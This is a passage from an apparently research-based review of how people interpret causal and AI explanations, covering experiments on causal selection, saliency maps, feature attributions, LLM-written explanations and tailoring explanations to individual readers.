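The applicant is 89% sure, but she is right only half the time. Real receivers might be nearly as confident, since the average answer in the conjunctive version of the experiment was 85 out of 100. If the software names her card balance, she may decide that she owes far more than other applicants, even though large balances are common and new jobs are rare.

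Misreading the causal structure could do her more harm. Suppose she knows that new jobs are rare and large balances common, and the software names her new job. Going by the frequencies in the second experiment, she will be 72.5% sure that the bank refused her only because she had both a new job and a large balance. But the software chose which factor to name at random, so its choice is no evidence of whether the bank refuses people for either factor alone or only for both. If either factor is enough by itself, and she pays off the card and applies again, the bank will refuse her again because of her new job.

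Not all software chooses at random which factor to cite. Suppose a Shapley attribution compares the applicant, who has a new job and a large balance, with randomly chosen applicants, with a refusal counted as 1 and an approval as 0. Of those applicants, 20% have a new job and 80% a large balance, independently of each other. If the bank refuses only people with both factors, the new job gets 0.72 and the balance 0.12, so the higher score goes to the rarer factor, which is also the one people tend to cite in this case. If either factor is enough for refusal, each gets 0.08, and the software has to break a tie where most people would cite the common factor. If the comparison is instead with someone who has neither factor, the two tie under both rules, so whether the receiver can safely infer the bank's rule depends on the reference group.

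Navarre, Konuk and colleagues (2024), in *Functional Rule Inference from Causal Selection Explanations*, tested what happens when true explanations differ from the human pattern. Their 298 participants drew one ball from each of four urns, in which 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of the balls were coloured. Under a hidden rule, a draw won if it included either a coloured ball from the 40% urn or coloured balls from both the 90% and the 10% urns. After ten draws, participants predicted the result of all 16 possible combinations.

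People who saw only the draws and their results got 11.93 predictions right on average. Those who also read explanations citing the cause people would be expected to choose got 12.76. Those who read explanations citing other genuine causes got 11.01, fewer than people who read no explanation, even though these explanations were also true.

The helpful explanations were also more consistent. They named the 40% urn after all ten draws and added the 10% urn after four of them, while the unhelpful ones varied and sometimes named three urns at once. A participant who concluded that only the 40% urn mattered would have got 14 of the 16 predictions right without discovering the rule. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from the repeated mention of the 40% urn rather than from reasoning about why the explainer had chosen it.

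People may also fail to correct a misleading explanation when they have the evidence to do so. In *Show and tell*, Nam, Hughes and colleagues (2023) asked 156 people to work out which parts of a three-part device activated which others. Guessing would get a third of the connections right. Participants who watched the device ten times were 44% accurate, while those who read ten explanations from a robot were about 71% accurate. Seeing both did not improve on reading the explanations alone. Nam and colleagues also compared participants' answers with those of an ideal reasoner. Of the 53 people who had both kinds of evidence, 48 answered more like a reasoner who ignored what the device had done than like one who took it into account.

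The experimenters had told participants that the robot was truthful, so it was sensible to trust it. However, an applicant who trusts a bank's true but badly chosen explanation may also make little use of the records that could show her what she has misunderstood.

### What the receiver can do and see

Which cause people cite depends on more than rarity and causal structure. In *Do as I explain* (2024), Kirfel, Harding and colleagues had 590 people play a game with an imaginary teammate. A blue switch came on 80% of the time and an orange one 20%. In one round both came on, and the teammate, who did not know these figures, asked why the team had scored. In the next round she would be able to press a button connected to one of the switches.

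Suppose one switch is enough to score. If the button raises a switch's chance of coming on by 20 percentage points, she should use it on the blue switch, which is then certain to come on. If the button sets the chance to 90%, she should use it on the orange switch, because the team then scores 98% of the time, compared with 92% for the blue one. The useful cause to mention therefore depends on what the button does, even when the structure and the frequencies stay the same. In other versions the switches lost points for the team, and this also affected which switch was worth changing.

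Across twelve conditions, participants tended to favour explanations that pointed to the best switch to change. A model based only on this usefulness had a correlation of 0.61 with their choices, so other factors mattered too. Participants could also say that both explanations were equally good, which was arguably the most accurate answer because both switches had come on.

This makes it riskier to infer that a cited cause is rare. A friend who tells Nora to blame her lack of a certificate may have picked that cause because she can get one by spring, not because most applicants have one. A receiver who doesn't know what the explainer thinks she can change may mistake a practical hint for information about what is normal.

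Droop, Quillien and Bramley (2025), in *Unifying inference and selection in singular causal explanation*, found another departure from the simple pattern. They gave 284 people stories with four possible causes, two of them hidden. In one, a contestant on a cookery show passes by finishing a dish that the judge likes. Participants could see which dishes the contestant had finished but not which ones the judge had liked. When asked to choose one of eight statements to explain the result, they chose one about something they could not see 61% of the time.

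Droop and colleagues suggest that citing a hidden cause spares the listener the work of inferring it. If so, a considerate person explaining Nora's rejection would mention the forecast behind her score, which a letter citing only her short stay leaves her to infer.

When participants in this study chose a visible cause, they preferred the rarer one in both structures, rather than showing the reversal that Gerstenberg and Icard found. The researchers' theory predicts this preference for these stories, because each route to success needed two things. However, a version of their model without the part that favours some genuine causes over others fitted the choices better than the full version. *Unifying inference and selection in causal attribution* (2026) did find the reversal in a later experiment with 215 people, which again included causes that participants could not see. People chose the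 rarer cause when both were needed and the less rare one when either was enough.

Picking out "the" cause is also only one of several causal judgements people make, as Woodward (2026) argues in *What Explains Causal Selection*. An applicant may want to know, for example, whether her age made any difference. A letter that names only her short stay may pick out "the" cause well but not tell her whether her age mattered.

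### From billiard balls to rejection letters

None of these experiments gave the explainer and receiver different ideas of what is normal. Kirfel and colleagues taught everyone the same frequencies and rules, then removed one piece of information and asked people to infer it. The loan applicant's mistake also requires that she and the bank have different norms and each take their own for granted. People who infer so much from a cited cause would probably go wrong when the explainer had other norms in mind, but these experiments didn't measure how often that happens or how quickly people notice.

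The scenes were also far simpler than a hiring decision. Navarre (2024) points out in *Inferences from Causal Selection Explanation* that Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg's inference experiments covered only simple conjunctive and disjunctive structures and did not consider explanations that cite several causes together. Their participants also knew that there were just two possibilities and that Ben could cite only one cause. An applicant who reads "because of your short stay" does not know what else the company could have written. She may draw a weaker conclusion, or a stronger one about something the experimenters did not offer as an option.

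People say more when they can write what they like. Zhou, Besch and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Explanations Support Planning Under Uncertainty*, had 50 people write 1,200 messages guiding a partner through a maze to a treasure. The messages averaged 21 words and were longer for mazes with many corridors and dead ends, where a wrong turn is a bigger setback. These were directions, not statements of causes, but they suggest that people adjust how much they say to how easily the receiver can go wrong, which a rule that always cites one factor cannot do.

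Online recruitment probably made receivers look more careful than they are. Kirfel and colleagues excluded 27% of participants in their first experiment and 33% in the second, mostly to make sure that the rest had understood the scenes. This is sensible in a study of inference, but a company cannot exclude applicants who misunderstand how its system works.

Finally, Ben was supposed to be a person who had faced the same choice as the participants, so they had good reason to ask what they would have said in his place. Someone who knows a letter came from software may not reason this way, and experiments on explanations of AI decisions are needed to find out.

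## Experiments on explanations of AI decisions

Kirfel and colleagues' participants tended to read Ben's explanation as the one they would have given in his place. People seem to read explanations from software in much the same way, although software may reach its decisions very differently from people. Experiments on AI explanations are further complicated because participants who draw a wrong conclusion may have either misread a good explanation or correctly read a bad one.

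Bove and colleagues attribute a failure to the system if its prediction is wrong, if the explanation is unfaithful, or if faithful explanations contradict one another. They also describe three kinds of failure that can occur even when the prediction is accurate and the explanation faithful. The explanation may take the wrong form, as when doctors at a design workshop for a diagnostic tool wanted alternative hypotheses but were given the importance of each feature. Its content may contradict what an expert knows. Or the receiver may be misled by a cognitive bias, such as the tendency to find longer explanations more plausible. Bove and colleagues use the word "mismatch" only for the wrong form, but differences in background assumptions can cause all three kinds of failure.

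They accept that some failures involve both sides. If Nora and Aron get very different explanations, she may think the software is erratic, when it merely treats as different two applicants she considers alike. Explanations of wrong predictions are also hard to classify. Bove and colleagues call them misleading, but a faithful explanation of a mistake can reveal the mistake.

### The receiver's own view of the case

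In *A Psychological Theory of Explainability*, Yang, Folke and Shafto (2022) offer a theory of how people interpret heat maps, which highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced an image classifier. In this theory, people start by assuming the AI will label the picture as they would. They then compare the heat map with the one they would have drawn to justify each possible label, and shift their prediction towards the label whose map matches best.

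If *x* is the picture, *e* the heat map and *c* a label, the theory gives

P(*c* | *e*, *x*) ∝ P(*c* | *x*) × exp(−λ × [1 − similarity])

Before seeing the heat map, a person thinks the AI will choose label *c* with probability P(*c* | *x*). The similarity is 1 if the heat map perfectly matches the one people would draw for that label, and lower if it doesn't. The number λ sets how much a poor match counts against a label.

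For one picture in the experiment, the choice was between "toaster" and "quill". Without a heat map, participants favoured "toaster". Suppose they put its probability at 70%, the heat map has a similarity of 0.3 to the maps people draw for a toaster and 0.8 to those they draw for a quill, and λ is 5. The heat map then favours "quill" by a factor of e^(5 × 0.5) = 12.2, and the probability of "quill" rises from 30% to

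(0.3 × 12.2) / (0.3 × 12.2 + 0.7) = 0.84

These numbers are invented, but participants who saw the actual heat map did switch to "quill", which was the AI's answer.

To test the theory, Yang and colleagues showed people 89 pictures and asked which of two labels the AI had chosen. One group of 41 saw only the pictures, and another of 46 also saw heat maps. Separate groups of 65 and 72 people marked the regions that mattered for the correct label or for the alternative. Yang and colleagues could then use the first group's guesses and the marked regions to predict what people would conclude from the heat maps.

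Across the 89 pictures, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with how often participants guessed the AI's label. People's starting assumptions alone could produce much of that correlation. But the model predicted people's answers significantly less well when Yang and colleagues removed the heat maps from it, so the comparison with people's own drawings also contributed.

People who saw no heat map expected the AI to choose the correct label 73% of the time, though it had been right about only 30 of the 89 pictures. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that people project their own view onto the AI. But we would expect the same result if people simply assumed that AI is accurate, since most people can recognise the objects. Testing people on pictures they usually get wrong would separate these two possibilities.

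The heat maps helped most when the AI was wrong, raising the share of correct guesses by 14 percentage points. When the AI was right, they lowered the share by about 3 points, though this drop was too small to be sure of. They also made people less accurate on 33 of the 89 pictures. In practice, as in Harding and colleagues' model, an explanation can therefore leave its receiver worse off than no explanation.

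The average gain of 8 points therefore owes a lot to the researchers' choice of pictures, two-thirds of which the AI had got wrong. If the system had been wrong in only 5% of cases and the effects had stayed the same, the average change would have been

0.05 × 14 − 0.95 × 3 = −2.2 points

An explanation that looks helpful in an experiment full of errors could thus be slightly harmful to the users of an accurate system.

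People's own views matter differently when they judge explanations rather than use them to predict the AI. Participants in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all* (2025) favoured explanations they could readily accept given what they already knew or believed. In a loan scenario, at least 17 comments confidently named employment as critical, and at least 17 named annual income. Some participants dismissed gender, marriage and age as irrelevant to the AI's decision, though they had no way of knowing this. They may have meant that these factors should not matter. If a model used them anyway, an explanation that left them out to please these participants would hide what they objected to.

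Some participants also liked comparisons with their own earlier situation. One said that such a comparison "relates to me more". A bank that followed this preference would have told the applicant with 120 points about the change in her credit use, although reversing that change would not have got her the loan.

People sometimes give up their own view in favor of an explanation. In *The explanation makes sense* (2026), participants judged news articles using a language model's labels and explanations. They tended to side with the explanations, and their confidence rose even when the model's label differed from the reference label. Explanations that pointed to explicit evidence of bias in the article were the most persuasive, and participants' political leanings had little effect on their decisions.

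### Expectations about the output

If people ask why something happened instead of what they expected to happen, a surprised user should want a counterfactual explanation that mentions the expected output. Maria Riveiro and Serge Thill tested this in *'That's (not) the output I expected!'* (2021) with 181 people, who saw how a text classifier had sorted various texts. Factual explanations gave the reason the classifier chose a category, and counterfactual ones gave the reason it chose that category rather than another.

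Factual explanations suited outputs that participants expected. When the output was unexpected, neither factual nor counterfactual explanations seemed appropriate, although the counterfactuals appeared to contain some of what participants needed. Knowing which output a person expected was therefore not enough to explain an unexpected one.

In *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, Riveiro and Thill (2022) asked people what they would want to know. *Explanations, expectations and empirical studies* (Riveiro, 2024) reports that 162 people chose from a list and 55 answered in their own words. When the output matched their expectations, most wanted no explanation, and the rest wanted a factual one. When it didn't, those who chose from the list were divided, while those who wrote their own answers slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's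 internal workings produced the output.

Riveiro speculates that people may first want to know how a system works, and find counterfactuals useful once they understand the basics. This would fit Nora's case. "Had you stayed three years, we would have invited you" names the outcome she expected, but if she thinks the system scored her competence, she can't see why three years would matter. She first needs to know that it forecasts how long people stay. The evidence for this idea is weak, however, because people can want an explanation that would not help them, and here even what they wanted varied with how the researchers asked.

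A lack of surprise is also a poor guide to whether someone needs an explanation. *Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) argues that systems often explain themselves when nobody needs it, and recommends detecting situations likely to surprise the user. But suppose Nora expected a rejection because she thought she lacked experience. The letter would not surprise her, and she would not ask why. She would still spend a year gaining experience that the model does not use.

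Surprise can be a useful warning for someone who has to check a system's work. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people to rate six job applicants for a post in insurance and finance. Participants saw each applicant's CV and a suitability score that supposedly came from an algorithm. Three scores were accurate by the standard of an earlier panel of six graduate students, and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five features, such as work experience and English skills, had raised or lowered each score.

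The charts for the wrong scores contained visible clues to the errors. One chart counted English skills against an applicant whose CV described fluent English. Hunsicker and colleagues hoped that participants would notice such conflicts and move further from the wrong scores, but participants with charts stayed closer to those scores than participants without them. The effect was small, with a correlation of −0.17 between having charts and how far people moved from the wrong scores, and it came from an exploratory analysis. Charts made no detectable difference when the scores were accurate.

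Participants noticed that something was wrong. They found the wrong scores more unexpected than the accurate ones, with averages of 3.36 and 2.74 on a five-point scale. Their own ratings differed from the wrong scores by 27 points on average, compared with 15 for the accurate ones. In the statistical analysis, the violation of expectations accounted for the whole effect of accuracy on trust. But participants answered the questions about expectation and trust together, after giving their own rating, so anyone who disagreed with a score could have reported both surprise and low trust for that reason. The analysis therefore can't establish that surprise came first and caused the distrust.

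People can also carry expectations from one AI system to another. In a preliminary study for *Transferable XAI* (2026), 16 university students learned how one AI system made its predictions and then judged cases from a different one. Without an explanation of the second system, they tended to apply what they had learned about the first. One student did "mental math" with the first system's factors, although the second system used different ones. The study is too small to show how common this mistake is, but a loan applicant could plausibly make it if one lender explained its scoring and another did not.

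### Habits of reading

People can misread an explanation for reasons unrelated to their beliefs about the case. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied explanations that colour each word of a text by its importance to a model. They told participants that darker red meant greater importance, showed them coloured sentences, and asked them to rate how important a particular word had been to the model from 1 to 7, a task close to reading a number off a chart.

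In the main study, 50 people each rated words in 150 English reviews, giving 7,500 ratings. The researchers had assigned the colours at random, so only a word's colour carried any information about its importance. Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, as it should. But longer words also got higher ratings, up to a length of about eight letters. Words in longer sentences got lower ratings, and ratings rose gradually as the experiment went on.

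Strongly positive or negative words also got higher ratings than their colours warranted. Schuff and colleagues think participants partly answered the easier question of how important the word would be to them. Some comments support this. One participant rated a full stop only 3 despite its red colour, because they could not see why punctuation would matter. A model may well respond to punctuation, and a receiver who corrects the explanation in this way loses the information that would have surprised them.

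Schuff and colleagues repeated the study with 25 German speakers and a fact-checking task, and then with 60 people and colours from a real attribution method. Word length had an effect in all three studies, sentence length in two, and emotional words only in the first, though the German study did not test for emotional words. If a company coloured the words "left" and "resigned" equally in Nora's covering letter, she might think "resigned" had counted for more because it is longer. This problem is easy to fix, since bar charts removed the effect of word length.

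In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations*, Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues (2023) found the word-length effect again in sentences from Wikipedia, with 64 people who saw random colours and 36 who saw colours based on Shapley values. The colours of neighbouring words also affected how important a word seemed. With random colours, a strongly coloured "New" could make "York" seem more important, because people read "New York" as a unit. An unrelated neighbour made a word seem less important by contrast. Some of these effects reversed with Shapley values, so designers can't correct for them with one simple rule. Jacovi and colleagues present their result only as proof that such distortions exist in a plausible setting.

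In Bove and colleagues' terms, these failures are the reader's. The colours were random, so there was no model for them to misrepresent, and participants only had to say what the colours conveyed.

Many recent language models write out their reasoning step by step in ordinary prose before they answer, and people naturally read each step as leading to the next. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps influenced later ones and asked people to identify those steps. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing.

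Even on questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time. This suggests that participants read the text in a similar way and were not just guessing at random. A person can follow such a text as an argument and still be wrong about how the model got from one step to another. If a model wrote "Nora stayed only briefly in her last job, so she may leave soon, so I rank her low", most readers would assume that the short stay lowered her rank, but it may not have.

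### Expertise

Wang and Yin (2021), in *Are Explanations Helpful?*, compared explanations on a familiar task and an unfamiliar one. They had 782 people predict whether defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 people predict whether spruce or fir was the main tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about the first subject. Each person made 32 predictions, saw the model's prediction for each case, and could then change their own. All but a control group also saw one of four kinds of explanation: two forms of feature attribution, similar cases, and counterfactuals.

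Wang and Yin tested whether explanations helped people understand the model, recognise when its predictions were uncertain, and trust it when trust was warranted. The effects differed greatly between the tasks, and on the forest task many of the explanations helped with none of these. Learning that altitude raised the probability of spruce is of little use to someone who doesn't know where spruce grows.

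But this experiment compared tasks, not experts with lay people. Most people who feel they know something about crime are not experts on reoffending, and predicting what a person will do differs from predicting which trees grow somewhere in more than how familiar the subject is.

*AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared experts with novices on decisions about tutoring. Novices followed the AI more readily, which made them more accurate overall but also led them to accept more of its mistakes. Experts sometimes rejected correct suggestions. Written reasoning mainly made people more likely to accept the AI's suggestions, whether or not they were correct. Neither explanation strategy in the study significantly improved performance.

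Expertise did not always make a difference. In Hunsicker and colleagues' experiment, 88 of the 218 participants had experience as recruiters, and the researchers found no sign that this changed the effect of the charts. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) reports that novices rated explanations more positively than experts did, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold (p = 0.082). The experts also complained more about missing detail, which is weak evidence that the difference is real.

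Knowing how to solve the particular problem may matter more than general expertise. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) separated participants by whether they knew how to solve each problem. Those who did were most accurate when they saw only the AI's solution, because they could check it themselves. For participants who didn't know how to solve the problem, a summary of the model's reasoning was the most harmful type of explanation and made them especially likely to accept a wrong answer. They did best with an explanation that gave arguments for and against the answer.

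In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, people rated explanations of a fact-checking verdict as more useful than no explanation only when they knew nothing about the claim. Their familiarity with the claim had no detectable effect on how often they agreed with the AI.

An applicant has this kind of knowledge about some things but not others. Nora knows better than anyone why she left her last job, and would notice at once if the company had the wrong date. She has no comparable way to check a statement that the model ignores experience. A fluent paragraph from the company about why experience is a poor predictor may make the statement more convincing to her, but it won't help her tell whether the statement is true.

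### Feeling that one understands

Researchers often ask people whether an explanation was clear, useful or satisfying, but people may rate an explanation highly because it matches what they already believe. For example, applicants who believe that experience decides everything might prefer a false letter about experience to a true one about length of stay. If the researchers then asked what another year of experience would have changed, readers of the false letter would give the wrong answer.

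In Hunsicker and colleagues' study, people with charts rated their understanding of the algorithm at 3.04 out of 5, compared with 2.58 for people without them, but they were worse at resisting its mistakes. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes an earlier study by Chromik and colleagues in which people felt they understood a model after reading explanations but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

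*A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) asked people to work out what goal an AI agent had learned to pursue. Participants rated two kinds of explanation similarly for ease and understanding, but were about 20 percentage points more accurate with one than with the other. Among people who used one of the methods, however, the more confident were right more often. Confidence might therefore help a company identify which readers don't understand a letter explaining a decision, even if average ratings don't show which of two letters works better.

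Explanations written by language models make the problem worse because they are so easy to read. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding a language model's text to a visual explanation raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26. Those ratings don't measure whether anyone understood the AI better. In the user studies for *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), people found summaries of a model's reasoning easier to follow than the raw text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, summaries of that kind did the most harm to people who couldn't solve the problem. The two studies used different tasks, but together they give good reason not to choose an explanation by how easy people find it.

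It is less certain that agreement with the receiver's view inflates the ratings. *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection* (2025) tested this directly. Some participants saw explanations in which one part supported a claim's accuracy and another counted against it. They found these mixed explanations useful, but were no better at spotting misinformation with them. The researchers suspected confirmation bias, since everyone could find something in a mixed explanation to support their first opinion. If so, people who saw mixed explanations should have changed their minds less often and become more confident than the others. The researchers found no strong evidence of this, because participants in every group mostly stuck to their first decision.

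Agreement can also be legitimate. An applicant who already believes that the company cares most about how long people stay will like a letter that confirms it, and she will also understand the decision. A test can distinguish understanding from agreement only when the receiver's view differs from the system's behaviour. Yang and colleagues' experiment meets this condition, because anyone who assumed that the AI saw what they saw would misjudge its mistakes. The heat maps made such misjudgements less common. A company could similarly ask applicants about cases in which its model departs from common sense, such as whether a candidate with ten years' experience and a short last job would get an interview.

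Later studies have supported some older findings better than others. Word length again affected how people read coloured text with new participants and another explanation method. The finding that explanations can persuade people to accept wrong outputs goes back to at least 2019, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 extend it to text written by language models. There is less agreement about when explanations help. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey of user studies whose results were often inconsistent across trust, understanding and task performance. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) concludes from earlier work that explanations can affect people's perceptions and their objective performance in opposite directions.

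## Tests of explanations tailored to the receiver

Since the same explanation can help one person and mislead another, researchers have tried tailoring explanations to particular receivers. *Bridging the Dual Nature* (Terfloth, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which human tutors with accurate information about what learners already knew adjusted their explanations and communicated more effectively. Model reconciliation assumes that the explainer has such information from the start. When that information is missing, software can build a record of what a person knows or collect that information during a conversation, or a company can tell a language model what kind of reader to write for.

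### Remembering what the receiver knows

Spillner, Zargham and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Uncommon Ground*, propose a method of explanation for household robots and other devices that deal with the same person repeatedly. They assume that people ask why a robot did something because it surprised them, and that the robot must therefore have relied on a fact or rule the person doesn't know or doesn't accept. In their method, the robot reports this fact or rule, which they call the "uncommon ground".

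Suppose a robot has helped someone bake a birthday cake. The icing has to stay cool until the party, the cake is too big for the fridge, and the weather is cool, so the robot puts the cake on the patio table. The person asks why. The answer "Because it has to stay cool" is true but doesn't help, because she already knows that. She may not realise that the cake won't fit in the fridge, or that it is colder outside than indoors. Or she may know both but think that a cake shouldn't be left on a patio.

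To choose an answer, the robot keeps a list of the facts and rules it uses and gives each one stars based on the robot's history with her. A fact gets three stars if she told it to the robot, two if the robot's records show she has observed it, and one if it is a common fact she has agreed with before. A rule gets three stars if she has endorsed it, two if she has followed it herself, and one if the robot has used it without her objecting. The robot then reports whichever fact or rule behind its decision has the fewest stars. Nothing in its records suggests she knows the temperature outside, so it tells her the patio is cool.

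Giving a star for silence is risky, because someone who didn't object may not have noticed. Spillner and colleagues also acknowledge that several facts may have no stars and that people change their minds. The method works worst at a first meeting. Nora has never dealt with the company, so no fact about its scoring system would have a star, and the rule couldn't choose among them. The rule would at least stop the company from citing only her eighteen months, since she supplied that figure herself.

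An explainer with no history with the receiver can rely on what people usually expect. Sember and Zukerman (2013) did this in *Strategies for Generating Micro Explanations for Bayesian Belief Networks*, written around 1989, for a program that weighs competing hypotheses. They assumed that when the causes of a hypothesis make it more likely than before, readers expect the program's belief in it to rise. One sentence is enough if it rises, but the program explains why if it falls. For example, belief in one hypothesis fell even though its support rose by 10%, because support for a rival rose by more than 20% and the evidence had nearly ruled out the third. A company could likewise assume that most applicants think its system scores competence, and correct this misconception in every letter.

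Neither paper reports a test with users. Munduku (2026), in *Learning from How Users Interpret*, tested a stored profile of each receiver, which recorded what people pay attention to rather than what they know. First, 122 people wrote down how they interpreted four everyday offers, such as a mobile-phone plan. Each offer came with six kinds of information, including price, travel and availability. Software then used these texts to estimate which kinds each person focused on and which they mentioned together.

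The participants then read explanations of recommended leisure activities, such as a concert. Each explanation had six sentences, and only their order varied. The tailored version began with the sentences about whatever the participant usually dwelt on, and it put the two kinds of information they most often combined next to each other. Each participant also read one version ordered to fit another participant's profile, one ordered to fit the average profile of everyone else, and one ordered by a small language model that had the participant's own profile.

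After each explanation disappeared from the screen, participants answered one question about a detail and one that required them to combine information. They got 86.5% right with their own order, 73.0% with the language model's, 66.0% with another person's and 63.9% with the average one. This is a surprisingly large effect for a change of order, and part of it may be due to memory. Every version contained the same facts, so additional information can't explain the difference. The tailored order had no detectable effect on whether people would accept the recommendation.

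### Adjusting the explanation in conversation

Someone who explains face to face can learn about the receiver along the way. The explainer starts with a guess about what the receiver understands and an idea of what he should understand. She says something, watches how he reacts, revises her guess and helps him with what he still needs to understand. Researchers call the watching "monitoring" and the help "scaffolding", because the explainer withdraws the help once the receiver can manage alone. The receiver also influences what the explanation covers. Nora might first ask why the company rejected her and then, on learning that the score is a forecast, want to know how anyone can forecast how long she would stay.

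It is difficult for software to monitor whether people understand an explanation. *Contextualized Dynamic Explanations* (2026) points out that people's questions and actions may reveal too little about what they have understood, while stopping to test them disrupts the conversation. Asking people whether they understand is unreliable, because they often feel they do when they don't.

Terfloth and colleagues tested what an explainer should talk about. Trained assistants explained the board game Quarto! to 104 students without the game in front of them. Some assistants focused on the game's pieces, board and rules, some on what matters in play, such as strategy, and others connected the two. Students who heard the connected version were better at applying what they had learned, but did no better on questions about what they knew. The effect on application was modest, explaining about 4.5% of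 the variation in scores.

The assigned condition determined what each assistant focused on, regardless of the listener's needs, so this experiment doesn't show whether adapting an explanation to the listener helps. But if the result carries over from board games, "We score applicants by how long they are likely to stay, because replacing staff is expensive" may help Nora decide what to do next more than either half of the sentence would alone.

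In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested a chatbot that adapts to the receiver. In interviews with nine people, participants generally read the charts correctly, but when they wanted to know something a chart didn't show, they often assumed an answer. For example, one kind of chart has a curve that shows how an applicant's score would change if a single input changed, and participants took properties of the curve as evidence of how important that input was. Giving them the right explanation as well, on a dashboard or through an ordinary chatbot, did not reliably correct this mistake.

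The new chatbot therefore addresses the misunderstanding first. It identifies what the user wants to know and checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the question. If not, it tells the user why, then presents an explanation that can. Ordinary explanation software calculates all the values, and the language model interprets the questions and words the replies.

Xuan and colleagues tested this with 316 people and a system that decides on credit limit increases. Each participant saw a chart of either feature attributions or curves for two sample applicants. One group got a brief note with the chart, another had a chatbot that only explained what they couldn't learn from the chart, and another had the full chatbot. Chatbot users had to ask at least five questions about each applicant. Everyone then answered ten questions about two new applicants, without the chatbot. The correct answer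 to six of the ten was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Chart only | Chatbot states the chart's limits | Full chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions, feature attributions | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |
| Unanswerable questions, feature attributions | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| Unanswerable questions, curves | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |

For feature attributions, Xuan and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 49.3% with the chart alone to 76.0% with the full chatbot. Calculated from their separate scores, these figures would be about 44% and 72%, but the gain is about 27 points either way. For curves, they report a rise from 40.1% to 72.0%.

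A participant who answered "cannot tell" every time would have scored 60%, better than either group that had only a chart. But the chatbot users shown feature attributions also did better on the answerable questions, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell". Chatbot users spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the others, and the extra time may explain some of their advantage. It can't explain the difference between the two chatbots, whose users spent about the same time.

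The test mainly measured whether people knew what they could conclude from an explanation, not whether they could predict the system's decisions. Their ratings would have been a poor measure of that knowledge. Among people who saw feature attributions, those whose chatbot only stated the limits understood the explanation better than those who had just the chart, but rated it as less detailed.

### Asking a language model to write for an audience

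The easiest way to tailor an explanation is to tell a language model who will read it. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-Why* by asking GPT-4 to explain questions such as "Why do leaves change color in the fall?" to readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. For 400 of the questions, people acting as teachers judged which level each explanation suited. They picked the intended level about half the time, compared with the third expected from guessing.

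For comparison, Joshi and colleagues collected explanations from the web for 40 questions, and judges matched 79% of these to the intended level. This was a demanding standard because the researchers took the elementary versions from a forum for simple explanations and the graduate versions from research papers, which are probably easy to tell apart. GPT-4 wrote longer answers with rarer words for more educated readers, but a standard readability formula placed most of its explanations between high-school and college level, regardless of the intended reader.

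Joshi and colleagues also asked people at each level of education whether an explanation told them something new that connected with what they already knew. GPT-4's explanations did so about 20% less often than those from the web. For people with graduate degrees in physics, GPT-4's explanations were both informative and written for their level on only 19% of questions.

These are readers' judgements, not tests of comprehension, and GPT-4 is now an old model. Newer results are mixed. In *Mind the Prompt* (2026), language models explained plans to readers with different expertise. People identified the intended reader 49.8% of the time in a construction example and 62.4% in a farming one. Participants also rated their understanding higher after the software adapted an explanation. *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?* (2026) found that many of the most capable models use constructions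 that are grammatical but unlike human writing and are associated with difficulty in comprehension. It suggests that training for tasks such as coding and mathematical reasoning doesn't necessarily favour language that is easy to follow, so a more capable model may not write a clearer letter.

*ReLay* (Chan, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested comprehension directly, using summaries of medical research. The 50 participants, none with medical training, each read three summaries written by experts. For three other pieces of research, they first asked a chatbot running on GPT-5.2 at least three questions, and it then wrote each of them a summary based on the conversation. They scored an average of 9.83 out of 12 with the personalised summaries and 9.03 with the expert ones. Twenty-seven people did better with the personalised summaries, and 13 did worse.

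Tailoring may not explain all of the improvement. The personalised summaries were shorter, averaging 285 words compared with 398, and readers had discussed the research before reading them. Everyone also read the expert summaries first. To isolate the effect of tailoring, the researchers would have needed a group that had the same conversation but then read a general summary by the same model.

Readers also gave the personalised summaries higher ratings on all nine scales, including clarity of explanation and fit to their needs. But readers who gave higher ratings did not understand more; the correlations between ratings and comprehension were no larger than 0.08.

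### When the explainer guesses wrong

Tailoring can fail because the explainer is wrong about the receiver. In Munduku's experiment, people did about 20 percentage points worse with another person's order than with their own, but no worse than with the average order. A wrong guess therefore lost the benefit of tailoring but did no further harm. This result covers only changes of order, because everyone still got all six sentences. If the robot wrongly recorded that the baker knew the temperature outside, it might tell her about the size of the fridge and leave out the temperature, which she needed.

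A language model may also invent facts about the receiver. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), a model explaining film recommendations made up a viewing history or a taste for some genre when its instructions contained nothing about the user's preferences. A similar invention in a rejection letter could be more serious. If Nora's letter said she had left her last job for a better offer, when in fact her employer had closed down, she might reasonably think this false claim was the reason for her rejection.

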